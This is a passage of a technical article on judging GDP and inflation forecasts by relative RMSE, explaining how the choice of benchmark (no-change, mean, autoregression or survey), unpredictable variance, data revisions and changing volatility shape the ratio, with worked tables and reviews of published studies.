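How easily a forecast of GDP growth beats the no-change benchmark depends on the share of the variance that is transitory, meaning that it comes from movements that are gone by the time of the outcome. High variance alone does not make the benchmark easier to beat, because the variance cancels from the ratio. If every swing in GDP growth doubled in size, the ratio for the mean forecast would stay the same.

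Split the target into a mean, a persistent part with variance P, and a transitory part with variance U that is uncorrelated over time and with the persistent part. If r is the autocorrelation of the persistent part at the horizon in question, then

MSE of no-change = 2P(1 − r) + 2U

MSE of mean = P + U

The MSE of the no-change benchmark includes the transitory variance, U, twice. The persistent variance, P, adds to it only to the extent that the persistent part changes between the two dates, which is very little when r is close to one. In the next table r is 0.9. The informed forecaster observes the persistent part and predicts that nine-tenths of it will remain, which gives an MSE of 0.19P + U.

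| P | U | Autocorrelation | Mean against no-change | Informed against no-change | Informed against mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.72 | 1.34 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

The last two series have the same total variance. The mean forecast beats no-change by 22% on the mostly transitory series but loses to it by 34% on the mostly persistent one. The informed forecaster can predict very little of the transitory series and much of the persistent one, yet the ratio against no-change is lower, and so looks better, for the transitory series.

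### Newspaper forecasts of Canadian growth

*Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (May 2026) forecasts Canadian GDP growth and inflation from the text of more than 50,000 newspaper articles. It uses 244 predictors, which record the articles' topics, tone, tense and uncertainty, in seven machine-learning models and three combinations of those models. All ten beat the random walk for GDP growth at every horizon from one to eight quarters, with relative RMSEs between 0.64 and 0.77.

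The study does not give a formula for the random walk. Its target is the quarterly log change in real GDP, so the benchmark presumably repeats the latest quarterly growth rate. (A random walk in the level of GDP would instead predict zero growth every quarter. In a sample this volatile, a mean forecast would barely beat that, and ratios of 0.7 would be far more impressive.)

If quarterly growth had no autocorrelation, a mean forecast would have a relative RMSE of 0.71 against a no-change benchmark at every horizon. The combination of all seven models scored 0.66, 0.68, 0.73, 0.72 and 0.71 at one, two, four, six and eight quarters. Dividing by 0.71 gives about 0.94 and 0.96 at the first two horizons and between 1.00 and 1.03 at the rest. The scores barely worsen at longer horizons, even though useful information about quarterly growth normally fades within a few quarters. Any forecast that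 converges to the mean will have a relative RMSE near 0.71 against no-change.

The evaluation sample, from the first quarter of 2003 to the third quarter of 2023, also includes the pandemic. Year-on-year growth in DBnomics' *Canada* ranges from −12.2% to 12.4% between 1962 and 2023, and both extremes date from 2020 and 2021. No-change forecasts do especially badly when a collapse is followed by a rebound. Suppose that growth is 0.5% in every quarter except for a fall of 11% followed immediately by a rise of 9%, roughly the size of Canada's fall and recovery in 2020. One quarter ahead, the no-change forecast misses by 11.5, 20 and 8.5 points in successive quarters. A constant forecast of 0.5% misses by 11.5 and 8.5 points and is right the rest of the time, so its relative RMSE is 0.58. At longer horizons, the collapse and the rebound each produce two errors in the no-change forecast, one when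 the quarter is being forecast and one when its growth rate is used as the forecast for a later quarter. The constant forecast's relative RMSE is then 0.71.

The published ratios have the same pattern, lowest at the one-quarter horizon and close to 0.7 at longer ones. They are therefore compatible with models that forecast little or no better than the mean. They do not prove this, because the mean's actual score depends on the autocorrelation of Canadian growth in this sample, which the study does not report. Ratios against an autoregressive benchmark could help settle the question. The study lists such a benchmark, but its tables give ratios only against the random walk.

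Its inflation results may have a similar explanation. The combined models scored 0.62 at two quarters and 0.69 at six, but 0.97 at four and 0.88 at eight. Newspapers are unlikely to be more informative about inflation six quarters ahead than four. But if the price index was not seasonally adjusted, the no-change forecast compares the same season at four and eight quarters and opposite seasons at two and six. A mean forecast would score 0.62 at two quarters if the autocorrelation at that lag was −0.30, and 0.97 at four quarters if it was 0.46.

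This problem does not affect comparisons among the study's own models, because their errors are all divided by the same benchmark error. If a model with newspaper predictors beats an otherwise identical model without them, the text improves the forecast, whatever the benchmark.

### The Theil ratios in a 2004 speech

The Reserve Bank of Australia's 2004 speech *Better Than A Coin Toss?* used a no-change benchmark to examine whether forecasters had improved or the economy had become easier to forecast. Forecast errors for Australian growth and inflation had roughly halved between one decade and the next. The speaker called the comparison with a naive rule a crude test. The forecasts are for one year ahead, from a newspaper's panel for Australia and the Survey of Professional Forecasters for the US. The errors are mean absolute errors in percentage points, so the ratios are not relative RMSEs.

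| Series | Forecasters 1984–93 | No-change | Ratio | Forecasters 1994–2003 | No-change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian GDP growth | 1.81 | 2.68 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| US GDP growth | 1.12 | 2.05 | 0.55 | 1.35 | 1.47 | 0.92 |
| Australian inflation | 1.77 | 2.61 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.63 | 0.56 |
| US inflation | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.96 |

All eight ratios are below one, and the speech concludes from this that the forecasters added value. A stricter standard for growth is the ratio for a forecast of mean growth. When errors are normally distributed, the mean absolute error is a fixed fraction of the RMSE, so this ratio should again be about 0.71 if growth rates a year apart are uncorrelated.

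By that standard, the Australian forecasters of 1984–93 did slightly better than a constant forecast of mean growth, but that margin would disappear if the correlation between growth rates a year apart was −0.11. The two growth ratios for 1994–2003 are above 0.71, so the constant forecast would have done better unless growth was positively correlated from year to year. Only the American ratio of 0.55 is hard to explain without forecasting skill. The constant forecast would have needed a correlation of −0.65 to score that well, so the American forecasters of 1984–93 probably did know something about the coming year.

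The inflation rows show that temporary movements can make forecasters of any series look better against the no-change rule. In July 2000 Australia introduced a goods and services tax, which raised year-on-year inflation for four quarters. If the figures include it, the no-change rule missed both the rise and the later fall, while forecasters had known the date of the tax well in advance. This may partly explain the ratio of 0.56. US inflation had no comparable episode in that decade, and the forecasters' average error there was only 0.02 points smaller than the rule's.

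### When no-change is hard to beat

The best-known case of a no-change forecast beating other forecasts also concerns US inflation. In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, Atkeson and Ohanian (2001) evaluated models based on the Phillips curve, the idea that inflation tends to rise when unemployment is low. Their benchmark was the forecast that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. Over 15 years, none of the models was more accurate than this benchmark, and neither were the Federal Reserve Board's forecasts. In *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, Stock and Watson (2008) report that the 264 versions of the models had relative RMSEs between 0.99 and 1.94.

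This benchmark is strong partly because it repeats the average of the last four quarters instead of the latest quarter, which removes much of the transitory noise. Suppose that quarterly inflation is a trend, slow enough to treat as constant, plus noise with variance U. The average of the next four quarters contains noise with variance U/4. Forecasting it with the latest quarter adds U, for an MSE of 1.25U. Forecasting it with the average of the last four quarters adds only another U/4, for an MSE of 0.5U. The second forecast's RMSE is 37% lower, although an author could call either forecast a random walk.

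The replies concentrated on the sample and the horizon. Fisher, Liu and Zhou found in 2002 that Phillips curve forecasts had beaten the same benchmark in 1977–84, and that they did so again for some measures of inflation in 1993–2000. Stock and Watson had shown in 2007 that the benchmark's advantage over other forecasts from past inflation was specific to the four-quarter horizon and to Atkeson and Ohanian's sample period, 1984 to 1999. Diron and Mojon later found that at eight quarters, a constant forecast of 2% was more accurate for one measure of inflation between 1995 and 2007, while the no-change forecast was still the best at four. (They chose the 2% after the fact, so nobody could have been sure of it in 1995.)

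The broader finding held despite these objections. In their review, Stock and Watson conclude that since about 1985, Phillips curve forecasts have not on average beaten good forecasts based on past inflation alone. Their preferred benchmark splits inflation into a persistent trend and transitory noise, allows the variance of each to change over time, and forecasts that inflation will return to the current trend. It resembles Atkeson and Ohanian's benchmark in 1984–99 but differs from it in other periods.

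Earlier studies mostly compared Phillips curve forecasts of inflation with autoregressions, with ambiguous results. In 1984–99, the Phillips curve models were about as accurate as an autoregression, but the no-change forecast was considerably more accurate than both, so the autoregression was the easier benchmark to beat.

### Choosing a benchmark

Stark's evaluation of the Survey of Professional Forecasters reports the survey's RMSE relative to both no-change and autoregressive forecasts, so dividing one ratio by the other compares the two benchmarks. The figures below are relative RMSEs for forecasts three quarters beyond the survey quarter, over 1985–2007 except for the bond yield, which starts in 1993. Growth and inflation forecasts are quarterly and are evaluated against first-release outcomes.

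| Target | Survey against no-change | Survey against autoregression | Autoregression against no-change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.76 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.15 |

An autoregression, which uses only past growth, beats the no-change forecast of GDP growth by nearly as much as the survey does. Stark attributes the survey's advantage over no-change to the low persistence of quarterly growth. For the other three targets, the no-change forecast was harder to beat than the autoregression. A table that compared the survey only with the autoregression would have shown an 11% gain for inflation, even though the survey had no gain over no-change.

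The no-change forecast is attractive because it requires almost no choices by the researcher, no estimation and no long history, and it adjusts as soon as a lasting shift appears in the data. These are good reasons to use it for unemployment, interest rates and often inflation. For quarterly GDP growth, however, it is too easy to beat. A single freak quarter causes two large errors, one when the forecast misses it and another when that quarter's growth becomes the forecast for a later quarter. The researcher must also define "the latest value", which may be growth over a quarter or over a year.

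When a series has little autocorrelation, its past values can't predict it much better than its mean does. A ratio below one against the mean forecast therefore implies some information about the timing of strong and weak quarters, or at least a better estimate of average growth. The mean forecast fails when the average changes over time. Stock and Watson say that a constant forecast works terribly for US inflation over their full sample, which starts in 1953.

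Autoregressions adapt to the series being forecast. The simplest version gives the mean forecast when its slope is zero, and the no-change forecast when its slope is one and it has no intercept. *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates* cites a 2013 review by Chauvet and Potter, who found that a regression on the last two values of GDP growth is generally hard to beat. But an autoregression requires choices about lags, estimation windows and method, and each choice can weaken the benchmark. Stark fitted one autoregression that steps forward a quarter at a time and another with a separate equation for each horizon. For inflation four quarters ahead, the survey forecasts had a relative RMSE of 0.83 against the first and 0.74 against the second.

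A survey of professional forecasters is the most practical benchmark for a new model, because the model's users could read the survey instead. Surveys also include judgement and recent news that a regression on past values cannot use. Stock and Watson report that Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007) found that surveys nearly always beat the best model based on past inflation over 1985–2002. More recently, Clark and Mertens, quoted in Croushore (2025), call professional surveys competitive but not fully optimal. However, many countries and series have no long-running survey, and the panelists may have had data that were not available to the model. Readers also need to know which benchmark was used, because a ratio of one can be an achievement against a survey but not against a constant.

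Since no benchmark is hard to beat for every series, the simplest remedy is to report at least two. For GDP growth, one can be the no-change forecast, for comparison with older studies, and the other can be the mean or an autoregression. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* uses a no-change benchmark and up to three autoregressions. It also includes the individual forecasts and outcomes, so readers can add their own benchmarks.

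Suppose a model has a relative RMSE of 0.70 against no-change and 0.98 against the mean. Dividing 0.70 by 0.98 gives the mean forecast's own relative RMSE against no-change, 0.71, so almost all of the model's 30% improvement came from the choice of benchmark. When an author reports only the 0.70, a reader with the outcomes can calculate the target's autocorrelation over the evaluation sample, look up the mean forecast's score in the first table above, and divide 0.70 by that score to estimate the model's relative RMSE against the mean.

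## What can a ratio near one hide?

A relative RMSE near one can come from two accurate forecasts or from two nearly useless ones. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. RMSEs of 1.00 and 1.02 give a ratio of 0.98, and so do RMSEs of 2.90 and 2.96. The first two forecasts account for almost nine-tenths of the target's variance, while the other two do little better than always predicting the mean.

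Dividing each RMSE by the standard deviation of the target distinguishes these cases. In *Measuring Colombia's Informal Output*, the model's RMSE for quarterly GDP growth is 1.014 standard deviations, and that of a first-order autoregression is 0.992. The relative RMSE is 1.02, but neither forecast is much more accurate than predicting the mean of the series.

A third possibility is harder to detect. One forecaster may be much more skilful than the other, while unpredictable movements in the target cause most of both forecasters' errors. This can produce the same RMSEs as two useless forecasts, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't distinguish the two cases.

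### How unpredictable variance compresses the ratio

Let m be the best forecast anyone could make with the available information, and let ε be the part of the outcome that this information cannot predict, so that y = m + ε. The error of an actual forecast f is then

y − f = ε + (m − f)

Squaring and averaging makes the cross-product vanish, because ε is uncorrelated with everything known when the forecast was made. This leaves

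MSE = N + A

where N is the unpredictable variance (the variance of ε) and A is the avoidable error, the average of (m − f)². Bias, badly estimated coefficients and neglected information all add to A. For a forecast f and a benchmark b,

relative MSE = (N + A_f) / (N + A_b)

N appears in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards one. In the next table, the forecast's avoidable error is 0.5 and the benchmark's is 1.0. The last column shows the score of a perfect forecaster, whose avoidable error is zero.

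| Unpredictable variance N | Relative MSE | Relative RMSE | Relative RMSE of a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.95 |
| 19 | 0.975 | 0.99 | 0.975 |

The forecaster avoids half of the benchmark's avoidable error in every row, but the improvement in RMSE shrinks from 29% to about 1%. Rearranging the formula shows why:

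skill score = (A_b / (N + A_b)) × ((A_b − A_f) / A_b)

One minus the relative MSE is the product of two factors. The first is the share of the benchmark's MSE that anyone could have removed, which depends on the target and the benchmark. The second is the share of that avoidable error that the forecaster removed, which is what most people mean by skill. If the available information could predict 2 of the roughly 20 squared percentage points of variance in annualised US GDP growth, a forecaster who used it perfectly would still have a relative RMSE of 0.95 against a benchmark that always predicts the mean.

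Subtracting one RMSE from the other does not solve the problem, because the difference also shrinks as N grows. In the table, it falls from 0.19 points (1.41 − 1.22) with N = 1 to 0.08 points (3.16 − 3.08) with N = 9. The difference between the MSEs is 0.5 in both cases, because N cancels in the subtraction. Reporting that difference next to the ratio preserves the information, although the difference is in squared units and chance affects it more when N is large.

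The forecasts from the opening example can now be split in several ways.

| RMSEs | Assumed N | Avoidable errors | Share of avoidable error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 1.02 | 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.54 | 7% |
| 2.90 and 2.96 | 4.0 | 4.41 and 4.76 | 7% |
| 2.90 and 2.96 | 8.0 | 0.41 and 0.76 | 46% |

The target's variance is 9, and N is the part of it that the available information cannot predict. If N is 4, the remaining 5 was predictable, and the two forecasters captured only about 12% and 5% of it. If N is 8, only 1 was predictable, and they captured 59% and 24% of it. The forecast errors are the same in both cases, so choosing between these interpretations requires knowing N.

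### Why nobody can observe the unpredictable variance

Forecast errors show the sum of N and A but not the size of each. Apart from chance, N cannot exceed the lowest MSE anyone has achieved with the same information, because A cannot be negative. The errors do not set a lower limit on N, since someone may yet find a better method. N also falls as information arrives, so it is smaller for a forecast made late in the quarter than for one made a year earlier.

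Many different methods can have similar errors because N is high, or because they use the same data and overlook the same thing, so similar errors alone don't establish a high N. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) supports the first explanation for probability forecasts under a logarithmic loss, showing that all methods converge on the same loss floor when almost nothing is predictable.

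Applying the same methods to different targets gives better evidence. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, forecast hourly returns for 1,000 US stocks and got almost flat forecasts. The problem largely disappeared when they forecast the trading volume of the same stocks in the same way. This suggests that the return forecasts were flat more because returns are hard to predict than because the models were defective, but it still doesn't give a value for N.

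Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, derive a tighter upper limit for models with many predictors. Such models fit some of the noise in their training data, and this adds to their later errors. The size of this effect, relative to N, has a lower bound L that depends only on the predictors and the method, so a researcher can calculate it without knowing N. In the notation used here,

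N ≤ MSE / (1 + L)

With an MSE of 9.5 and an L of 0.25, N is at most 7.6, so at least 1.9 of the MSE was avoidable in principle. Chen and colleagues find a negative skill score for their own forecasts of US stock market returns, but calculate that at least 20% of the variation in returns is predictable.

"Predictable" here means predictable by someone who knows the true relationship. The best machine-learning models achieve only 1–2% for monthly returns, and doing better may require more data than will ever exist. For one interest-rate series, however, the bound was 10% and a more flexible model reached it. Applying the bound to GDP growth would be risky because the proof requires large samples and shocks that always come from the same distribution. GDP data cover a few hundred quarters at most, and these include both calm and turbulent periods.

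### How data revisions add to it

Some of the unpredictable variance comes from how GDP is measured. Jacobs, Sarferaz and colleagues (2018), in *Can GDP measurement be further improved?*, describe each published growth figure as the true value plus measurement errors called noise and news. Noise, such as a sampling error in a survey, is unrelated to true growth and makes the published series more volatile than the truth. News is information that reaches the statistical agency only later. It is unrelated to the early figure, and leaving it out makes the early series less volatile than the truth.

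The choice of release therefore affects N. The first release contains noise that a forecaster cannot foresee. Later releases may remove some of that noise, but the forecaster then has to predict news that even the agency lacked at first.

The choice of data release can change a relative MSE even when the forecasts stay the same. Stark's RMSE for current-quarter GDP growth is 1.40 points against the first release and 1.68 against the next quarter's figures, so the MSE rises from 1.96 to 2.82. Suppose that a benchmark had an MSE of 4.00 against the first release and that the revisions were unrelated to both sets of errors. The revisions would add 0.86 to each MSE and raise the relative MSE from 0.49 to 0.58.

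Separating news from noise requires several releases, because only noise makes revisions predictable. The US publishes two estimates of output, one from spending and one from incomes, which would be equal if both were measured perfectly. With one release of each, the model used by Jacobs and colleagues has six unknowns and only five statistics to estimate them from, but with two releases it has ten unknowns and fourteen statistics. Using four releases for 2003–2014, Jacobs and colleagues found news and noise in both estimates, with a larger share of news in the spending estimate. Their combined measure of growth was more persistent than either published series, which suggests that some of the apparent unpredictability of GDP growth is measurement error.

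Noise does not always dominate, however. *Macroprudential Policy and Downside Risk* (2026) constructs a monthly GDP series and estimates the ratio of the variance of true GDP to the variance of published GDP, rather than assuming its value, because the ratio could be above or below one.

### Mincer and Zarnowitz's relative mean square error

Mincer and Zarnowitz recognised in 1969 that a ratio of MSEs could hide useful forecasts. Their "relative mean square error" is this article's relative MSE with an autoregressive forecast as the benchmark. They preferred this benchmark to the no-change rule because it makes better use of the series' past. They fitted the autoregressions to data from 1947 onwards, using two or five past quarters depending on the series.

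Their next step was to divide each MSE into three parts:

MSE = (mean of y − mean of f)² + (1 − β)² Var(f) + (1 − r²) Var(y)

Here β is the slope from a regression of outcomes on forecasts, and r is their correlation. The bias and slope parts are Murphy's losses from bias and amplitude, multiplied by the variance of the target. The residual part would remain if the forecaster used the regression line to correct the bias and slope. Dividing the forecast's residual part by the benchmark's gives a corrected relative MSE.

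They applied this to annual forecasts for 1953–63 by business economists, labelled E, F and G. The table gives their results for forecasts of year-to-year changes in gross national product (GNP) and three other series.

| Target | Forecasters | Relative MSE | Corrected relative MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | E | 1.07 | 0.73 |
| GNP | F | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| GNP | G | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Consumption | E | 2.31 | 0.63 |
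| Consumption | F | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Plant and equipment | E | 2.12 | 1.94 |
| Industrial production | E | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Industrial production | F | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Industrial production | G | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The ratio in the first row is near one but hides a real difference. Forecasters E predicted an average rise in GNP of $11.3 billion a year, when the actual average was $19.8 billion. Bias made up 35% of their MSE and the slope part another 9%. But they were better than the autoregression at telling strong years from weak ones. Their forecasts had a squared correlation of 0.41 with the outcomes, compared with 0.18 for the autoregression. A reader who knew about the bias could have made good use of these forecasts.

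For the quarterly predictions of changes in GNP by forecasters G, the relative MSE rose from 0.70 one quarter ahead to 0.96 four quarters ahead. After correction for systematic errors, the ratio rose only from 0.67 to 0.71, so most of the apparent loss of skill came from those errors.

Correction doesn't always lower the forecasters' ratios. For industrial production the corrected ratios are higher because the autoregressions had larger systematic errors than the forecasts. For plant and equipment, a volatile series, forecasters E did badly with or without correction. Tulip and Wallace's objection to the regression R² also applies to the correction, because it relies on lines fitted after the fact, here to at most eleven annual outcomes. The corrected ratio measures the information in the forecasts, while the uncorrected ratio measures the accuracy users got.

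Mincer and Zarnowitz also showed that two equally accurate forecasts can contain different information. Regress the outcomes on the forecast and the benchmark together. Let p be the share of the variance left unexplained by the benchmark that the forecast can explain, and let q be the share left unexplained by the forecast that the benchmark can explain. The order in which the two enter the regression cannot affect what remains at the end, so

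corrected relative MSE = (1 − p) / (1 − q)

If this ratio is one, p equals q. Both can be zero only if the two corrected forecasts are identical. Otherwise, each forecast contains information that the other lacks, and a combination of the two is more accurate than either alone.

For predictions of changes in GNP by forecasters E, p was 0.36 and q was 0.11. The forecasters had therefore already used much, though perhaps not all, of the information in past GNP. For plant and equipment, p was only 0.04 and q was 0.53, so users would have done better to start from the autoregression. In most of the other cases, q was close to zero.

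Unpredictable variance can make the benefit of combining forecasts look trivial. If two unbiased forecasts have the same MSE and their errors have a correlation of c, the MSE of their average is (1 + c)/2 times the MSE of either one. Suppose N is 9, each forecast has an avoidable error of 1, and the avoidable parts are uncorrelated. The errors then have a correlation of 0.9 because both contain the same ε. Averaging halves the avoidable error but lowers the MSE only from 10 to 9.5, a relative MSE of 0.95.

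This is also a reason to be cautious about reports of unrelated forecast errors. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes GDP growth forecasts from a method based on measures of economic complexity, and suggests combining them with the International Monetary Fund's forecasts because the two sets of errors were nearly independent. If the errors were uncorrelated, averaging two equally accurate forecasts would halve the MSE. But forecasts of the same outcomes share the same unpredictable shocks. Their errors could be uncorrelated only if N were almost zero or the avoidable errors offset each other, and neither is likely for GDP growth.

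Errors calculated one series at a time can also hide differences in how well forecasts rank the series at a given date. Wan and colleagues prove that such differences can exist even when the forecasts have equal errors for each series. Two forecasters of growth in twenty countries could have the same relative MSE for every country, even if only one of them could usually tell which countries would grow fastest.

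### Weak forecasts at the Federal Reserve

Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, found a case where the best forecasts in a comparison were still weak. They compared three sets of US forecasts. One came from a DSGE model, which derives movements in the economy from the decisions of households, firms and the central bank. Another came from a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), which predicts several series from their joint past. The third was the Greenbook, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for policy meetings. The forecasts date from 1992 to 2004, and the models used only data available at the time.

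For GDP growth, the DSGE model had a lower RMSE than both competitors at every horizon. Earlier researchers had considered such results a success for DSGE models. Edge and Gürkaynak then regressed the outcomes on each set of 104 forecasts.

| Forecast of GDP growth | Slope, current quarter | R², current quarter | Slope, three quarters later | R², three quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE model | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
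| BVAR | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Greenbook | 0.64 | 0.13 | −0.12 | 0.00 |

A good forecast would have a slope near one and a high R². Here even the best forecasts accounted for little of the variation in growth, and the Greenbook had almost no information beyond the current quarter. A constant forecast equal to average growth over the same period did about as well as any of them. The DSGE model's RMSE was significantly lower than those of the BVAR and the no-change forecast, but not significantly different from those of the Greenbook and the constant. (The model may have deserved a slightly better score, because the authors discovered too late that their population data contained artificial jumps.)

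Edge and Gürkaynak concluded that there was little to forecast in this period, meaning that N, in the notation above, was close to the whole variance. They added that a correct model would have failed too, so the weak forecasts were not evidence against the DSGE model. For inflation, they reason, as in the earlier discussion of inflation targets, that successful policy removes the predictable movements. The argument is weaker for GDP growth. A central bank tries to stabilise inflation and the gap between actual and potential output, and they acknowledge that growth may be predictable even when that gap is not.

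In a comment published with the paper, Christopher Sims objected to calling the forecasts poor. He argued that a forecast is poor only if a feasible alternative would have been better, and that the constant was not feasible because it used the average of future data. The DSGE model had beaten the feasible statistical alternatives by a significant margin. It had also predicted some of the changes in interest rates, which suggested to Sims that it had correctly captured how policy kept growth and inflation stable. He also noted that data revisions are about as large as forecast errors, which makes such comparisons difficult.

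Ricardo Reis, the other commentator, doubted that effective policy explained the weak results. The model's errors in 2008–10 were large and persistent, and Reis thought bigger shocks had exposed its faults. He also pointed out that economists had developed the model's structure while looking at data up to the 2000s, so even forecasts from 1992 data benefited from some hindsight.

The dispute is largely about how much of the error was avoidable, which the RMSEs do not measure. Sims's standard is right for judging forecasters, because they can only be blamed for missing what someone could have predicted. The low R², whatever its cause, matters more to a policymaker deciding how much to rely on the forecasts.

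### When a small improvement is valuable

Even a tiny improvement can be worth having. In *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson (2008) forecast the monthly return on US stocks in excess of the interest rate, with the historical average as the benchmark. After they ruled out slopes with the wrong sign and negative forecasts, their forecasts from share prices relative to ten-year average earnings had a skill score of 0.43%, or a relative RMSE of 0.998.

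To value this, they consider an investor who likes high average returns and dislikes variance, with risk aversion γ. Write the excess return as μ + x + ε, where x is a signal with mean zero. Without the signal, the investor holds a fixed share of wealth in stocks and earns an average excess return of

S² / γ

where S is the Sharpe ratio, the mean excess return divided by its standard deviation. An investor who sees the signal holds more stocks when x is high and fewer when it is low, and earns

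(S² + R²) / (γ(1 − R²))

where R² is the skill score. When both R² and S² are small, the proportional gain is about R²/S². The monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.108, so S² was about 1.2%, and 0.43/1.2 is 36%. For an investor with a risk aversion of three, this adds about 1.7 percentage points a year.

The gain overstates the benefit, because the investor earns part of it by taking more risk and the calculation leaves out trading costs. Campbell and Thompson also calculate risk-adjusted benefits with limits on borrowing. These are generally positive, but not for every predictor and period.

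The result does not carry over directly to GDP. The percentage gain is large because the investor's starting return, which depends on S², is small. A finance ministry that plans its budget around a growth forecast has no such starting return. If its loss is proportional to the squared forecast error, a skill score of 0.43% reduces the loss by 0.43%. That reduction can still be worth a lot of money if the loss is large, but this depends on the decision and not on the ratio. There is also less reason to expect skill to be small for GDP, because patterns in GDP growth do not shrink through trading, as highly profitable patterns in stock returns do once investors discover them.

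Small skill scores can also go together with useful predictions of direction. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, considers forecasts of returns with a benchmark that always predicts zero. If p is the probability of getting the sign right, then

skill score = κ(2p − 1)²

where κ depends on the distribution of returns. With constant volatility, it is the squared average size of a return divided by the average squared return, which is 0.64 for a normal distribution. Zhang estimates 0.55 for the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow Jones index, whose daily returns include more extreme movements. The table uses 0.64.

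| Share of directions correct | Skill score | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.6% | 0.997 |
| 60% | 2.5% | 0.987 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.948 |
| 80% | 23% | 0.878 |
| 100% | 64% | 0.603 |

The formula assumes that forecasts have the best possible size given their directional accuracy. It also assumes that the chance of being right is the same for large and small movements, and that changes in volatility are known in advance. In simulations with real returns, forecasts of the wrong size often had negative skill scores even though they got the direction right more than half the time.

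For GDP growth, direction is better defined as above or below the mean than as positive or negative, because growth is positive in most quarters and a forecaster can usually get the sign right by always predicting an increase. The benchmark is then a forecast that always predicts the mean. If the assumptions hold, a forecaster who gets the direction right 60% of the time has a relative RMSE of only about 0.99. That accuracy could matter to a firm choosing between two plans, though it would take many quarters to distinguish it from luck.

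The formula fails for GDP growth when the benchmark is the no-change forecast and direction means whether growth will rise or fall. Suppose growth is normally distributed with no autocorrelation. A forecaster who always predicts the mean will be right about the direction 75% of the time, since growth usually falls after a strong quarter and rises after a weak one. The formula gives this forecast a skill score of 16%, but its actual score is 50%. The error arises because the formula requires a constant chance of being right, whereas the direction is easiest to predict after extreme quarters, when the coming change also tends to be largest.

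## What happens when the variance of GDP growth changes?

The formulas so far treat the variance of GDP growth as constant, but it can change a great deal. US growth became much steadier in the mid-1980s, at the start of what economists call the Great Moderation. In 2020, the pandemic caused very large swings in many countries. Euro area GDP fell by about 11.8% in the second quarter of that year and rose by about 12.5% in the third. When volatility changes this much, a relative RMSE can rise or fall even if the forecaster's ability to predict the economy stays the same.

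### A denominator from another period

Suppose a forecaster has an RMSE of 2 percentage points over a calm period in which growth had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The RMSE divided by the standard deviation is 1.33, so a constant forecast of the period's mean would have been more accurate. Suppose also that a longer sample has a standard deviation of 6 points because it includes a crisis. Dividing the same RMSE by that figure gives 0.33.

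Writing σ for a standard deviation shows where the difference comes from:

RMSE / σ of the long sample = (RMSE / σ of the evaluation sample) × (σ of the evaluation sample / σ of the long sample)

The last factor is 1.5/6 = 0.25 and does not depend on the forecasts. It is also the relative RMSE of a forecaster who always predicts the calm period's mean. With 6 in the denominator, any forecaster with an RMSE below 6 points appears to have skill, although 6 points is four times the standard deviation of growth in the calm period.

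Just a few quarters can cause such a gap. If growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 98 quarters, but is 30 points below its mean in one other quarter and 30 points above it in another, the standard deviation over all 100 quarters is 4.5 points. The mistake can also make forecasts look worse than they are, since dividing errors from 2020 by the standard deviation of the previous decade would make even good forecasts look very poor. Using the standard deviation of a more volatile country has the same effect as using one from a more volatile period.

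The mismatch is sometimes hard to spot. Machine-learning studies often rescale each series to have a standard deviation of one over the training data, so an RMSE in those units has already been divided by the training period's standard deviation. Hyndman and Koehler's mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a forecast's average absolute error by that of a no-change forecast over the training data, so it is also misleading if volatility changes afterwards. A relative MSE avoids the problem as long as both MSEs cover the same quarters.

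### How a few quarters decide the ratio

A few extreme quarters can determine the ratio of two MSEs, even when both cover the same period. In the next example, a model is less accurate than its benchmark over 98 ordinary quarters but more accurate in two extreme ones, where its errors are 25 points each and the benchmark's are 30.

| Quarters | Model's average squared error | Benchmark's average squared error | Relative RMSE |
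|---|---|---|---|
| 98 ordinary quarters | 5 | 4 | 1.12 |
| 2 extreme quarters | 625 | 900 | 0.83 |
| All 100 | 17.40 | 21.92 | 0.89 |

The relative MSE for the whole sample is a weighted average of the relative MSEs for its parts. The weight of each part is its share of the benchmark's total squared error, not its share of the quarters. Here the two extreme quarters have a weight of 82%, and

0.82 × 0.69 + 0.18 × 1.25 = 0.79

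which is the square of 0.89. The periods in which the benchmark failed most badly therefore count the most.

A small advantage in the extreme quarters is enough to change which forecast has the lower RMSE. Over the 98 ordinary quarters, the model's squared errors exceed the benchmark's by 98 in total. The model offsets this if it misses each extreme quarter by 29.2 points while the benchmark misses by 30. If both miss by exactly 30 points, the relative RMSE is 1.02. Large errors that both forecasts share pull the ratio towards one, just as unpredictable variance does.

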